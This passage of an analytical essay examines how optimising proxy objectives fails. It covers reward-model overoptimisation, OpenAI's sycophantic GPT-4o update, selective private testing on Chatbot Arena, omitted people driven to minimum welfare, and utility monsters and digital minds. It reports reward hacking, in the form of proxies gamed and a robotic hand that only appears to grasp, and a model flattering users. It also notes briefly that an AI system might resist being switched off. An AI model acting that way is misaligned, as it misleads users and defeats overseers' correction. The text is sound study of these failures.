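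Larger proxies had a smaller β. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. A KL penalty acted like stopping early and did not raise the gold score reached at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend heavily on the training settings.

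Independent, normally distributed errors would not produce such a fall, and Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may give long answers high scores even where extra length no longer helps. Fresh labels can repair this kind of fault. According to the fitted curve, covering the same distance *d* in *k* rounds of reinforcement learning, with a new reward model each time, would raise the final gold score by β*d* ln *k*, provided that α and β stay constant and the distances are additive.

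Gao and colleagues used a gold model rather than a person as the source of labels, and their experiments measure how far a proxy departs from that model. They acknowledge that this leaves out any gap between the labels and what people intend, and give the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without actually grasping it. If the gold model had scored flattery highly, the experiment would have counted more flattery as improvement. The scaling laws are therefore evidence of measurement error, of a kind that more data reduces. They provide no evidence about faults in combining several voters, because a single gold model is equivalent to a single voter.

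### Measurements from 2026

More data reduces even this error slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, start from the fact that *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers. The data therefore cannot support a better choice than the best of those answers. If quality is normally distributed, the possible gain grows like √(ln *M*), as it does in selection on noise. When they also account for *K*, the KL divergence that developers allow, the gain grows roughly as √min(ln *M*, *K*). Once *K* exceeds about ln *M*, further divergence brings no benefit and risks a decline. By this formula, squaring the number of comparisons from 600 to 360,000 raises the limit on the gain by only about 41 per cent.

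Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, much smaller proxies, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(ln *M*) accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gold score. Plain ln *M* accounted for 99.0 per cent, so the data are stronger evidence that the peak grows slowly than that it follows a particular formula. The pattern held when random noise reversed a third of the labels, but that noise was independent from one label to the next, so it averages out. They leave tests with human preferences to future work.

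*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) somewhat weakens the older pattern. It reports that the gold score did not rise and then fall under best-of-*n* sampling with up to 256 samples, so it looked for that pattern under reinforcement learning instead. Developers therefore cannot assume that a modest search is already past the peak. The finding is still compatible with the 2022 curves, because 256 samples correspond to a *d* of only about 2.1, and the gold score peaks later with a better proxy.

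A gold model can share biases with its proxies. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which the gold model was trained on votes on stories posted to Reddit, and the proxies came from the same model family. Part of the measured improvement could therefore be agreement between related models rather than better writing. A small audit, judged by another model from that family, did not settle the question.

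### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 about 500 million people used ChatGPT every week. On 24 and 25 April OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

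OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and that the weights on these signals shape the models' behaviour. The update it discusses added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the primary signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

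A small change in weights can be enough. Suppose an accurate answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.4 on thumbs, and a flattering one scores 0.8 and 0.9. With a weight of 0.2 on thumbs and 0.8 on the primary signal, the accurate answer wins by 0.88 to 0.82. With a weight of 0.4 on thumbs, the flattering answer wins by 0.84 to 0.76. (These figures are invented.)

Before the launch, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the users' approval. A larger trial of the same kind would have measured that approval more precisely. After the launch, user feedback was among the signals OpenAI monitored as it discovered the problem, so people's reactions did contain useful information once the company looked at them differently.

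This case is mainly a measurement error. A thumbs-up records a reaction to one answer, and OpenAI acknowledged in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that the update relied too much on short-term feedback and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The weight given to each signal is part of the rule, so the rule contributed. But this would be a rule fault only if the flattering version would still have won when the signals recorded what users wanted on reflection, and OpenAI's account gives no reason to think it would have.

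Other causes are possible, because the update also changed the model's memory of past conversations and added fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have caused the problem. Neither of OpenAI's statements describes a test that removed only the thumbs signal, so it is unknown how much user feedback contributed.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

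Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site fits the Bradley–Terry formula to the votes to give each model a score. Companies advertise high rankings on the site's leaderboard, so the score has become a target.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies privately tested many variants of a model and then released the one they preferred. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before it released its Llama 4 models, or 43 including those on the site's leaderboard for image tasks. A company that picks the top scorer selects partly for luck in the votes. In their simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary in the paper still gives about 100 points for ten variants.

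In a real test on the leaderboard, two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the site, disputes the size of the effect. It estimates that picking the best of 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes come in. It objects that the original simulation, which showed a gain of 100 points, drew scores from a normal distribution with an arbitrarily chosen spread. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixed chance with real differences between variants, which a leaderboard is meant to find.

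LMArena seems right about the identical copies. Their scores had margins of about 21 points either way, so a 17-point gap between them is unsurprising. But with margins that wide, picking the highest-scoring variant can still inflate its score. If the margins are 95 per cent intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical models would be overrated by about 20. LMArena's lower estimate corresponds to a standard error of about 5 points, which more votes per variant would produce. Chance therefore probably adds 10 to 20 points, and much of the simulated 50 may come from real differences between variants.

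The software developer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first public reply did not address cherry-picking. LMArena said in that reply that it publishes a score only for the model that a company releases, but the company can choose which model to release after seeing all the private scores. LMArena has since promised to mark a score as provisional if a company tested more than ten variants in parallel, until the released model has 2,000 fresh votes. Measuring the winner again in this way should work, because the measurement error differs from one variant to the next. The Bradley–Terry scores go wrong because companies select among them afterwards, not because of the aggregation rule.

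New votes would not correct a taste that voters share. Surge AI, which sells human data labelling and so has an interest in the matter, disagreed with 52 per cent of the 500 Arena votes it examined. It argues that voters favour answers that look impressive over answers that are correct, and that Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 to exploit this with bold text, bullet points and emojis. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built to resemble the Arena, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a language model as judge, so it is weak evidence about live human votes. Surge AI's reviewers and the Arena's visitors may want different things from an answer, in which case many of the disputed votes are not errors.

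## People and interests the objective leaves out

Visitors to Chatbot Arena may have odd tastes, but their votes affect its scores, whereas people who never visit the site have no influence. Anyone whose welfare doesn't enter a collective objective likewise has no effect on its value. Under optimisation, such people can expect to be harmed as well as ignored, because if resources are limited, the optimiser can use whatever they have to benefit the people whose welfare is included.

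### Why omitted features fall to the minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the state of the world by a list of features, each with a lower bound. True utility increases with every feature, while the proxy increases with only some of them. Raising any feature takes more resources, and the optimiser can reach only the states that fit within its resource limit.

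Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimiser settles on a state that maximises the proxy, every omitted feature is at its lower bound. If an omitted feature were above its lower bound, the optimiser could reduce it slightly without changing the proxy, then use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the proxy can't have been at its maximum. The result holds even if the designers measured every included feature perfectly, so it doesn't depend on errors, heavy-tailed or otherwise.

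Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the effect of leaving interests out of an objective with a system that recommends content. True utility is the sum of four features: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The sum of their squares can't exceed 100, so the highest possible utility is 20, with 5 of each. Suppose that no feature can fall below zero, and that the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy, the objective the system optimises, because these are easier to measure. The optimiser then raises both to about 7.1 and reduces the other two to zero. If the service began with 2 of revenue, 2 of engagement, 6 of diversity and 7 of well-being, its true utility would fall from 17 to about 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulation, true utility eventually fell below its starting value whichever two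 features they put in the proxy.

### One omitted person

Neth (2026) points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that a feature can be one person's well-being. The theorem then implies that a person left out of the objective ends up with the minimum well-being. This reading assumes that somebody has already settled how to compare one person's well-being with another's.

Neth gives an example with two features, *x* and *y*. Let *x* be Ana's welfare and *y* Dev's. Neither can fall below 0, and the budget requires 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, so each extra unit of a person's welfare takes twice as much of the budget as the one before. True utility is *x* + *y*, which is highest when both have log₂ 10, or about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. If the proxy is Ana's welfare alone, maximising it leaves Dev at 0. That uses 1 of the budget and leaves 19 for Ana, so her welfare and the total are both log₂ 19, or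 about 4.25.

Suppose both start at 3 and the optimiser uses up the spare budget before it takes anything from Dev.

| Stage | Ana | Dev | Total | Share of Ana's possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0% |
| Spare budget used up | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 | 47% |
| Dev loses 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 80% |
| Dev loses 2 | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 | 94% |
| Dev loses 3 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | 100% |

Nearly half of Ana's gain comes without any loss to Dev. But the optimiser also takes Dev's last unit of welfare, which adds only 0.08 to Ana's. If both start at 2, the total rises from 4 to 4.25, so optimising the proxy is better overall than doing nothing, even though Dev's welfare falls from 2 to 0.

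In a large population, the omitted person loses just as much, but each of the others gains even less. With 10,000 residents, a budget of 100,000 and the same costs, the best allocation gives everyone 3.32. If the objective leaves out only Eve, she loses all 3.32 and each of the others gains 0.00013. The total falls by about 2 out of 33,219, which the others would not notice.

Suppose instead that the planner surveys 100 residents at random and maximises the sum of their utilities. This works well for choosing between a park and a clinic, because either project affects surveyed and unsurveyed residents in much the same way. But an optimiser that can direct resources to individuals would give each of the 100 a utility of about 9.8 and leave the other 9,900 with none. Total utility would fall from 33,219 to about 980. The planner could prevent this by using the sample to estimate everyone's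 utility, or by allowing only policies that treat the two groups alike.

If the planner meant to count all 10,000 residents but lacks data on most of them, the fault is a measurement error that a full census would correct. The fault is in the rule itself if the rule defines only some people as members, and no survey of those members would reveal it.

The theorem depends on people competing for resources, because it assumes that raising anyone's welfare raises the cost. Some goods don't meet this assumption. A planner who wants clean air for the residents who count may have to clean it for everyone, and may also need the others to be healthy enough to work. How far this protects the others depends on whether the planner can find a cheaper way to supply only those who count, such as an air filter in each of their homes.

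### When the result is worse overall

Driving a feature to its minimum does little damage if the feature hardly matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore look for a condition under which optimising an incomplete proxy must do serious damage. Their condition is that, for any level of true utility, the set of states that are within budget and reach at least that level, ignoring the lower bounds, is compact. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction leads either over budget or below the chosen level. They prove that this condition holds exactly when optimising any incomplete proxy brings true utility as low as one likes, provided that an omitted feature has a low enough lower bound. In the example, if Dev's welfare could fall to −10, the optimiser would take it there to give Ana another 0.07, and the total would be −5.7.

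Neth finds this condition both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the actual lower bound may not be low enough. The example satisfies the condition, but when both people start at 2, the optimiser raises the total, because Dev's welfare can't go below 0. The condition is too strong because it excludes every true utility function that has a minimum. Suppose an S-shaped function squeezes *x* + *y* into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the order of the states. The optimiser still chooses 4.25 for Ana and 0 for Dev, which is still worse than 3 each, but the condition no longer holds.

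*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) also supports the second objection. It limits true reward to between −1 and 1 and still derives conditions under which a capable agent with a fixed objective causes a catastrophe. A catastrophe here is a result below a threshold that is no higher than what an agent with no information could achieve.

Neth proposes two conditions to replace compactness.

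- Minimal Balance: in every feasible state that maximises true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum.
- Actual Balance: at least one omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present state.

Under Minimal Balance, the proxy's maximum is never the best feasible state. Under Actual Balance, optimising the proxy eventually makes things worse than they were at the start. The example satisfies Minimal Balance, since Dev has 3.32 in the best state. It also satisfies Actual Balance if both people start at 3, because no state with Dev at 0 has a total above 4.25. It does not if both start at 2. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on how the states rank, so neither requires a precise scale of utility.

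Given such a scale, Neth also measures the loss. In the example, maximising the proxy instead of true utility results in 2.40 less true utility. Finding out about Dev and including him is worth doing if it would use up less utility than that. Compared with leaving things alone, maximising the proxy lowers true utility by 1.75 if both people start at 3 and raises it by 0.25 if both start at 2.

Neth justifies Minimal Balance by an analogy with bargaining, in which the features are agents dividing a fixed budget. True utility represents the best deal for all the agents, and the proxy represents the best deal for those present. Minimal Balance means that the deal for everyone gives something to at least one absent agent. This is plausible as an account of a fair deal but less convincing as a prediction of what bargainers would agree to. Real bargainers get something by threatening to refuse,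 and some of the beings an objective may leave out can't refuse anything.

Actual Balance easily fails when the features are people and true utility is the sum of their welfare. If each of the 10,000 residents starts with a welfare of 3, the total is 30,000. An optimiser that leaves out Eve raises the total by about 11 per cent, to 33,217, and reduces her welfare to 0. Neth allows true utility to include fairness and justice, and a function that gave enough weight to keeping everyone above the minimum would rank this outcome below the starting point, but somebody has to make that moral judgement before applying the condition.

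### Changing the proxy, or stopping

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider an optimiser that holds every omitted feature constant. If Ana and Dev each start at 3, it would raise Ana to 3.58 and leave Dev at 3. The total of 6.58 is close to the best possible 6.64. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to make a system avoid affecting a large and unknown set of features. But if the designers know about Dev, holding his welfare constant is easier than including it in the objective, because they don't have to compare it with Ana's.

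Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's more ambitious remedy is to change the proxy as circumstances change. The designers compare how much each feature would add to true utility for a given increase in cost, which the paper calls the feature's sensitivity. With Ana at 3.58 and Dev at 3, a little extra spending does 1.5 times as much for Dev as for Ana. So the designers make Dev's welfare the proxy until the two sensitivities are equal, which happens when Ana and Dev both have 3.32. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the proxy always consists of the most and least sensitive features, and everything else stays constant, the process converges on the best state. The proof requires compactness and other assumptions about the shapes of utility and cost.

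If the designers made Dev's welfare the proxy and never reviewed it, the optimiser would bring Ana's welfare to 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that, before the first review, an optimiser that wastes resources could do enormous damage to an omitted feature for a tiny gain. Against the worst such optimiser, the designers can do no better than switch it off immediately.

Neth objects that this remedy requires designers to measure every feature and its effect on true utility, although they used a proxy because they couldn't. They would also have to hold constant features that they may be unable to observe. These objections are strong, and they imply that rotating the proxy helps only the people whose interests it eventually includes. Neth still accepts that changing the proxy can sometimes prevent the failure.

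A less demanding remedy is to stop as soon as true utility begins to fall, then look for a better proxy. Designers need to know only whether things are getting better or worse. In the example, they would stop with Ana at 3.58 and Dev at 3. If both had started at 2, they would stop at 4 and 2, for a total of 6 instead of 4.25. Neth considers this plausible for public policy but points out that harm may appear late, that other events can raise or lower true utility at the same time, and that an AI system might resist being switched off.

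If the objective omits people, whether the designers discover the harm also depends on whom they ask. Ana's welfare rises at every stage of the table, so she would never report a problem. In the town of 10,000, an optimiser that takes Eve's last 3 units lowers the total by about 2, or 0.006 per cent, which no survey of the total would detect. The designers have to ask Eve, but if they knew to ask her, they could have included her in the objective.

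All these results concern the long run. The theorem describes the state at which optimisation ends, but doesn't show how soon an omitted feature starts to fall or how fast. In the table, an optimiser that stopped after 80 per cent of Ana's possible gain would leave Dev with 2 and the total unchanged at 6. Neth concedes that a theory of the short run would need further assumptions about how the optimiser moves, but thinks it foolish to hope that the failure will come too late to matter. The long-run result is still relevant to the amplification argument because more optimisation pressure brings the end state closer.

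### Who counts

*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) divides the design of a collective objective into standing (whose views it includes), measurement (how designers learn those views) and aggregation (how they combine them). Designers can't leave standing for the system to decide, because any procedure for deciding it already includes some views and leaves out others. For example, women gained the vote in the United States and elsewhere when men voted to give it to them.

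People can lack standing without anyone having decided to exclude them. Baum's example is an autonomous vehicle that learns how to drive from its occupants. The occupants benefit from speed, but much of the harm from pollution falls on people outside the vehicle, who have no say. Baum cites a study in which energy efficiency per mile varied by 13 per cent depending on how the vehicle was programmed. Elections also leave out children, and about a quarter of the world's people are under 15, though Baum thinks their exclusion may matter little as long as their parents have standing.

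Language models are trained on the judgements of a small share of their users. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues against aligning AI to pooled preferences, describes reinforcement learning from crowd-sourced preferences as the dominant method of alignment. This method doesn't record the preferences of people who rate no answers. The harm to them is probably modest for now, because they use the same model as the raters. The harm would be greater if a system trained this way could move resources from one group to the other.

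Under coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposed goal for an extremely advanced AI, the AI would do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* specifies that these people are "currently existing humans", so the AI would not directly count the interests of future people or animals. Defenders reply that humans care about animals, so human preferences already cover them.

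In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret compares leaving out animals to leaving out some humans. If an AI extrapolated only the wishes of men, or of one company's chief executive, everyone else would matter only as far as those included cared about them. Those included might care enough on reflection, but few people would accept the risk. Moret argues that the risk to animals is greater, since factory farming shows how little weight humans have given to their suffering. He proposes extrapolating the wishes of all sentient beings, but grants that other considerations could outweigh this proposal in practice.

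Neth's example suggests how much concern is enough. Suppose Ana cares about Dev and wants to maximise her own welfare plus a fraction of his. If the fraction is a tenth, Dev gets 0.86 instead of 3.32. If it is a nineteenth or less, he gets nothing, as if she didn't care at all. The threshold depends on the example's invented costs, but it shows that real concern can still be too weak to protect anyone. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result about objectives that include every feature but weigh them wrongly. If the feasible states are bounded, such an objective can be highest at any state where no feature can rise without another falling, including whichever of these states people like least. They don't estimate how likely this is.

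Concern for future people may well fall below such a threshold. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) notes that the objective can include future people's welfare if present people care about it, but that this concern probably weakens for people in the distant future. Baum reports that 41 studies of how people value the future produced annual discount rates from −6 per cent to infinity. If Ana discounted Dev's welfare at 5 per cent a year, her concern would fall below a nineteenth if he lived more than about 60 years from now.

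Another defence of including only living humans appeals to power. Only living humans can build an advanced AI or prevent others from building it, so on this view the list of who counts is an agreement among them to share control, and each remains free to care about animals. This explains why the list might be short, but anyone left off it is protected only by the concern of those on it, which Moret considers unreliable.

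Giving everyone standing also creates problems. Nobody can survey a cow or a person who has not been born, so someone has to vote on their behalf. If a small panel casts the votes of a billion future people, any mistake it makes affects all billion votes instead of averaging out. Baum notes that if AI systems had standing, their makers could copy them until they outnumbered human voters, but that denying them standing for that reason alone would resemble apartheid South Africa's treatment of its black majority.

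An optimiser or its owners may also be able to change who counts. Baum, in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that someone could influence such an objective by altering society itself, for example through fertility policy or genocide. The clinic gives the town's five residents an average utility of 6.4. Without Carla, who gets only 2 from it, the average would be 7.5, so the value of an objective that averages over whoever is alive would rise if she were removed. Fixing the list of members in advance would prevent this but would leave out everyone born later.

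## Sums of utilities: unequal weights, utility monsters and all-or-nothing preferences

Maximising a sum of utilities can leave one member with nearly everything, even when the sum includes everyone. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this as an objection to utilitarianism in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined utility monsters, beings that gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. The theory then seems to require "that we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw". Conversable Economist's *Robert Nozick Utility Monsters and Experience Machines* (2019) connects the monster with the more ordinary possibility that people vary in how much happiness they get from income. These differences are much smaller than those Nozick imagined, but under some conditions a small difference is enough to leave one member with nearly everything.

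### How a small advantage becomes a large share

Suppose a planner divides a fixed budget to maximise the sum of everyone's utilities, and person *i* gets utility *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ^(1−η)/(1−η) from an amount *x*ᵢ. (At η = 1 the formula becomes *w*ᵢ ln *x*ᵢ.) The weight *w*ᵢ measures how much person *i* benefits from resources compared with other people, and η measures how fast returns diminish. If a person's amount doubles, the value of the next unit halves at η = 1, but falls by only 7 per cent at η = 0.1 and by 0.7 per cent at η = 0.01.

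The sum is highest when an extra unit would add the same amount to it no matter who received it, since otherwise the planner could raise the sum by moving a unit from one person to another. An extra unit given to person *i* adds *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ^(−η) to the sum. Setting this equal to μ for everyone gives *x*ᵢ = (*w*ᵢ/μ)^(1/η), so each person's share of the budget is proportional to *w*ᵢ^(1/η).

The table gives the share of one person whose weight is 1.1 when everyone else's is 1.

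| η | Share when two people divide the budget | Share in a town of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 0.011% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 0.012% |
| 0.1 | 72% | 0.026% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | 58% |

With logarithmic utilities (η = 1), a resident whose weight is 10 per cent higher gets 10 per cent more resources. With nearly linear utilities, one resident in 10,000 gets more than half of the town's budget.

A weight of 1.1 could easily be a mistake, because it includes the exchange rate between one person's utility and another's, which nobody can set precisely. Suppose the correct weights are equal and η is 0.01. The mistake then leaves one person with almost nothing, yet the true sum is only 0.7 per cent lower than under an equal split. When utilities are nearly linear, the sum barely depends on how the planner divides the budget, so a slight error in the weights determines the division.

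A larger budget doesn't change these shares. At η = 0.1, the person with the lower weight gets about 56 from a budget of 200 and about 556 from a budget of 2,000. The shortfall from an equal split grows from 44 to 444, but that person has ten times as much as before. So an optimiser that only finds more resources increases the unfairness in absolute terms without making anyone poorer.

The constant share depends on everybody having the same η. Suppose instead that 10,000 residents have logarithmic utilities with a weight of 1, and that one being gains 0.1 from every unit, however much it already has. The planner gives each resident 10 units, the point at which another unit would be worth 0.1 to them, and gives the being the rest. The being gets nothing from a budget of 100,000, 90 per cent of a million and 99.99 per cent of a billion, while each resident still gets 10 units. A more efficient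 being would reduce the residents' allotment. If it gained 1 from every unit, they would get 1 unit each.

### Recipients made to score highly

A council divides its budget among existing residents, but an optimiser with more options may be able to create new recipients and choose them for how much they add to the sum. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider conscious machines as recipients of this kind. They replace "utility monster", which they consider pejorative, with "super-beneficiary", a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources.

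They list nine ways in which digital minds might achieve this. Several follow from ordinary facts about computers:

- Digital minds could be cheap to run. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, a planner short of energy would have a strong argument for favouring the digital minds.
- They could be fast. Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds with humanlike abilities could probably think at least thousands of times faster than people. A mind that packs thousands of years of experience into one calendar year would gain correspondingly more from that year.
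- They could feel more pleasure. Human pleasure fades with repetition, and evolution may have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, because an animal can lose its whole reproductive future in a few moments but can't gain as much so quickly. Engineers would not have to copy either limitation.
- They could have preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a preference that at least fourteen stars exist.

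Hardware speed matters most for the share formula. A rich person gains little from another house, whereas a digital mind could buy faster hardware and so have more life per year. Shulman and Bostrom expect the gains to be close to linear at low speeds and to diminish as the hardware approaches the limits of technology. At low speeds, then, the mind would resemble the being that gains 0.1 from every unit.

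A designer could also vary the size of minds. If well-being rises more slowly than resource use as minds get larger, the most efficient way to produce it is to build huge numbers of tiny minds. If it rises faster, a few giant minds are best. Human-sized minds would be the most efficient only if something special happened near that size, which Shulman and Bostrom think would be a suspicious coincidence.

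Searching through designs also makes errors in the weights worse. Suppose one person must share a budget with one new being, η is 0.1, and every possible design for the being has a true weight of 1. The optimiser estimates each design's weight with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 0.1, then builds the design with the highest estimate. The best of ten designs will typically have an estimated weight of about 1.15 and get 81 per cent of the budget. The best of a million will typically have an estimated weight of about 1.49 and get 98 per cent. The overestimate grows slowly with the number of designs, but the formula raises the weight to the tenth power.

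Shulman and Bostrom also count fast reproduction among the nine ways. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that this conflates a single being that outweighs people with a crowd of beings that outweighs them collectively. The objection is correct, and the difference matters because diminishing returns limit only the single being's share. With logarithmic utilities, a single being sharing resources with 8 billion people would need a weight of 8 billion to get half. But 80 billion digital minds, each with a weight of 1, would together get ten-elevenths, although none of them would get more than a person does.

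Familiar policies could have a similar effect without anyone maximising a sum. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of universal basic income. If digital minds qualified for it and multiplied quickly, an equal payment would have to fall below what a human needs to survive. A payment adjusted to equalise benefits would go mostly to digital minds, because the money that buys a human one more day might buy a digital mind another year.

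One response is to count only beings that already exist, so that the optimiser has no reason to create others. Shulman and Bostrom point out that, on a strict version of this view, nobody has a moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. Most people would therefore reject it, although weaker versions that give existing people some extra weight may be more acceptable. The restriction also does nothing about existing digital minds, which could still gain enormously from running faster.

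### Can anyone imagine the monster?

In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1986) argues that we can't use Nozick's utility monster to test a moral principle, because we can't imagine its life even dimly. For the sum of utilities to be highest when the monster has all of humanity's resources, its life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as other people's.

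This doubt also applies to near-linear utilities. At η = 0.01, a person who received the resources of 8 billion people would be more than 6 billion times as well off as a person with one share. If no life could be that good, then no real person has such a utility function, and the planner who relied on one made a measurement error.

Parfit's doubt gives utilitarians a reason to distrust their reaction to Nozick's story, and designers a reason to distrust any record that shows one being's welfare rising without limit. But a program can maximise a formula whether or not anybody can imagine the life it describes, so the doubt doesn't prevent an optimiser from acting on such a record. Designers could prevent that by capping recorded utilities.

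Parfit also described a utility monster that people can imagine, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living and contain nothing but "muzak and potatoes". If the population is large enough, its total happiness exceeds that of ten billion people with excellent lives. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. He thought nobody could create such a population in practice, because resources are limited and each life needs a good deal of them just to be worth living. Digital minds that need few resources would weaken that obstacle. Parfit added that a moral view should not depend on what is technically possible, but what is possible does determine whether an optimiser following that view ever does harm.

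### A monster in agony

Chappell (2021), in *Negative Utility Monsters*, agrees with Parfit that an enormously happy monster is hard to conceive. Giving the monster more years of good life would not make it easier to conceive. Trading fifty certain years for an even chance of a hundred years or immediate death seems irrational, which suggests that a second fifty years adds less value than the first. One possible reason is that fifty years are enough to complete most of a life's main projects.

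Suffering has no such limit, so Chappell imagines a being that can't die, lives for an extremely long time and is in agony throughout. Any resource that would spare a human one week of mild suffering would spare this being a year of torture. If nobody owns a pile of resources, giving all of it to the sufferer maximises the sum of utilities, and Chappell finds it very plausible that this is the right choice.

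If so, there is nothing wrong in general with one individual's interests outweighing everyone else's. Chappell suspects that Nozick's monster seems different because it is already well off, and many people think that benefits matter more when they go to those who are worse off. This view, prioritarianism, has its own version of the monster, which Chappell credits to Theron Pummer. If one being is much worse off than everyone else, a prioritarian rule could justify great harm to all the others for the slightest relief to that being.

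Chappell considers a case in which intuitions are less clear. One person has a well-being of −220 and nine others have −200. There are ten units of resources, and each unit would relieve two points of suffering for the worst-off person or one point for anyone else. Giving all ten to the worst-off person brings everyone to −200, for a total of −2,000. Giving one unit to each person leaves the worst-off at −218 and the others at −199, for a total of −2,009. Some people still prefer to divide the units equally. Chappell disagrees, because treating unequal needs identically seems unfair, but accepts that people can reasonably dispute this.

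The argument shows that a rule is not faulty merely because it gives everything to one being. It is a weaker defence of handing the whole world to an optimiser, because an optimiser with control over everything would face two objections that Chappell sets aside by using unowned resources. These are that morality can't demand unlimited sacrifice and that taking what people already have violates their rights. Chappell also considers a version in which humanity must die out a few years early to relieve the sufferer, and concedes that the utilitarian verdict is then much less obviously correct, though still defensible.

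### Should a true monster be served?

A convinced utilitarian can accept Nozick's conclusion. If a being gains more than everyone else loses, giving it the resources makes the world better by the utilitarian's only standard. Shulman and Bostrom write that, on a simple utilitarian view, if super-beneficiaries already exist, we ought to transfer all resources to them and let humanity perish once it is no longer useful. *Humans are utility monsters* claims that most people everywhere have always respected monsters of their own, though it stops short of calling respect for the monster a virtue of utilitarianism. The historical claim may be true, but a long record of sacrificing many people to a few is a poor argument for continuing to do so.

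Even someone who accepts that resources should go to a true utility monster has reason to worry about misidentifying one. Measured utilities may contain heavy-tailed errors, which can make an ordinary person look like a monster. Transferring resources to that person then lowers the sum of real utilities, so the transfer is wrong even by utilitarian standards.

Shulman and Bostrom prefer a compromise in which super-beneficiaries receive 99.99 per cent of resources and humans receive 0.01 per cent. By the total utilitarian standard, this is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. It might also be more than 90 per cent as good for humans as keeping everything themselves, because advanced digital minds could make the world much richer. The compromise appeals to anyone who is unsure which moral view is right, but a strict maximiser of the sum would reject it because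 giving super-beneficiaries everything produces a slightly larger total. Somebody therefore has to write the compromise into the rule. Shulman and Bostrom think it is harder to make sure that the compromise survives when humans are a tiny and slow minority.

### Rescaling utilities to give everyone equal influence

Another response to the utility monster is normalisation, which rescales everyone's utilities before adding them so that nobody's are larger overall than anyone else's. Equal-range scaling gives each person's best option a utility of 1 and their worst a utility of 0. Equal-variance scaling multiplies each person's utilities by the factor that gives them a variance of 1 across the options.

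In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) tentatively favour equal variance. They write mainly about one person who is unsure which moral theory is true, but they think their arguments also bear on comparisons between people. They aim for "equal say", which they make precise in two ways.

In one argument, each person's utilities for the options are the coordinates of a point. Someone indifferent between all options has the same number in every coordinate and no influence on the choice, so a person's influence is the distance from their point to the nearest point of complete indifference. With ordinary straight-line distance, giving everyone equal influence means scaling their utilities to have equal variance. If distance is instead the largest difference in any coordinate, the utilities are scaled to have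 equal range. If it is the sum of the differences, they are scaled to have an equal average distance from the median option, a scaling that MacAskill and colleagues call MADAM.

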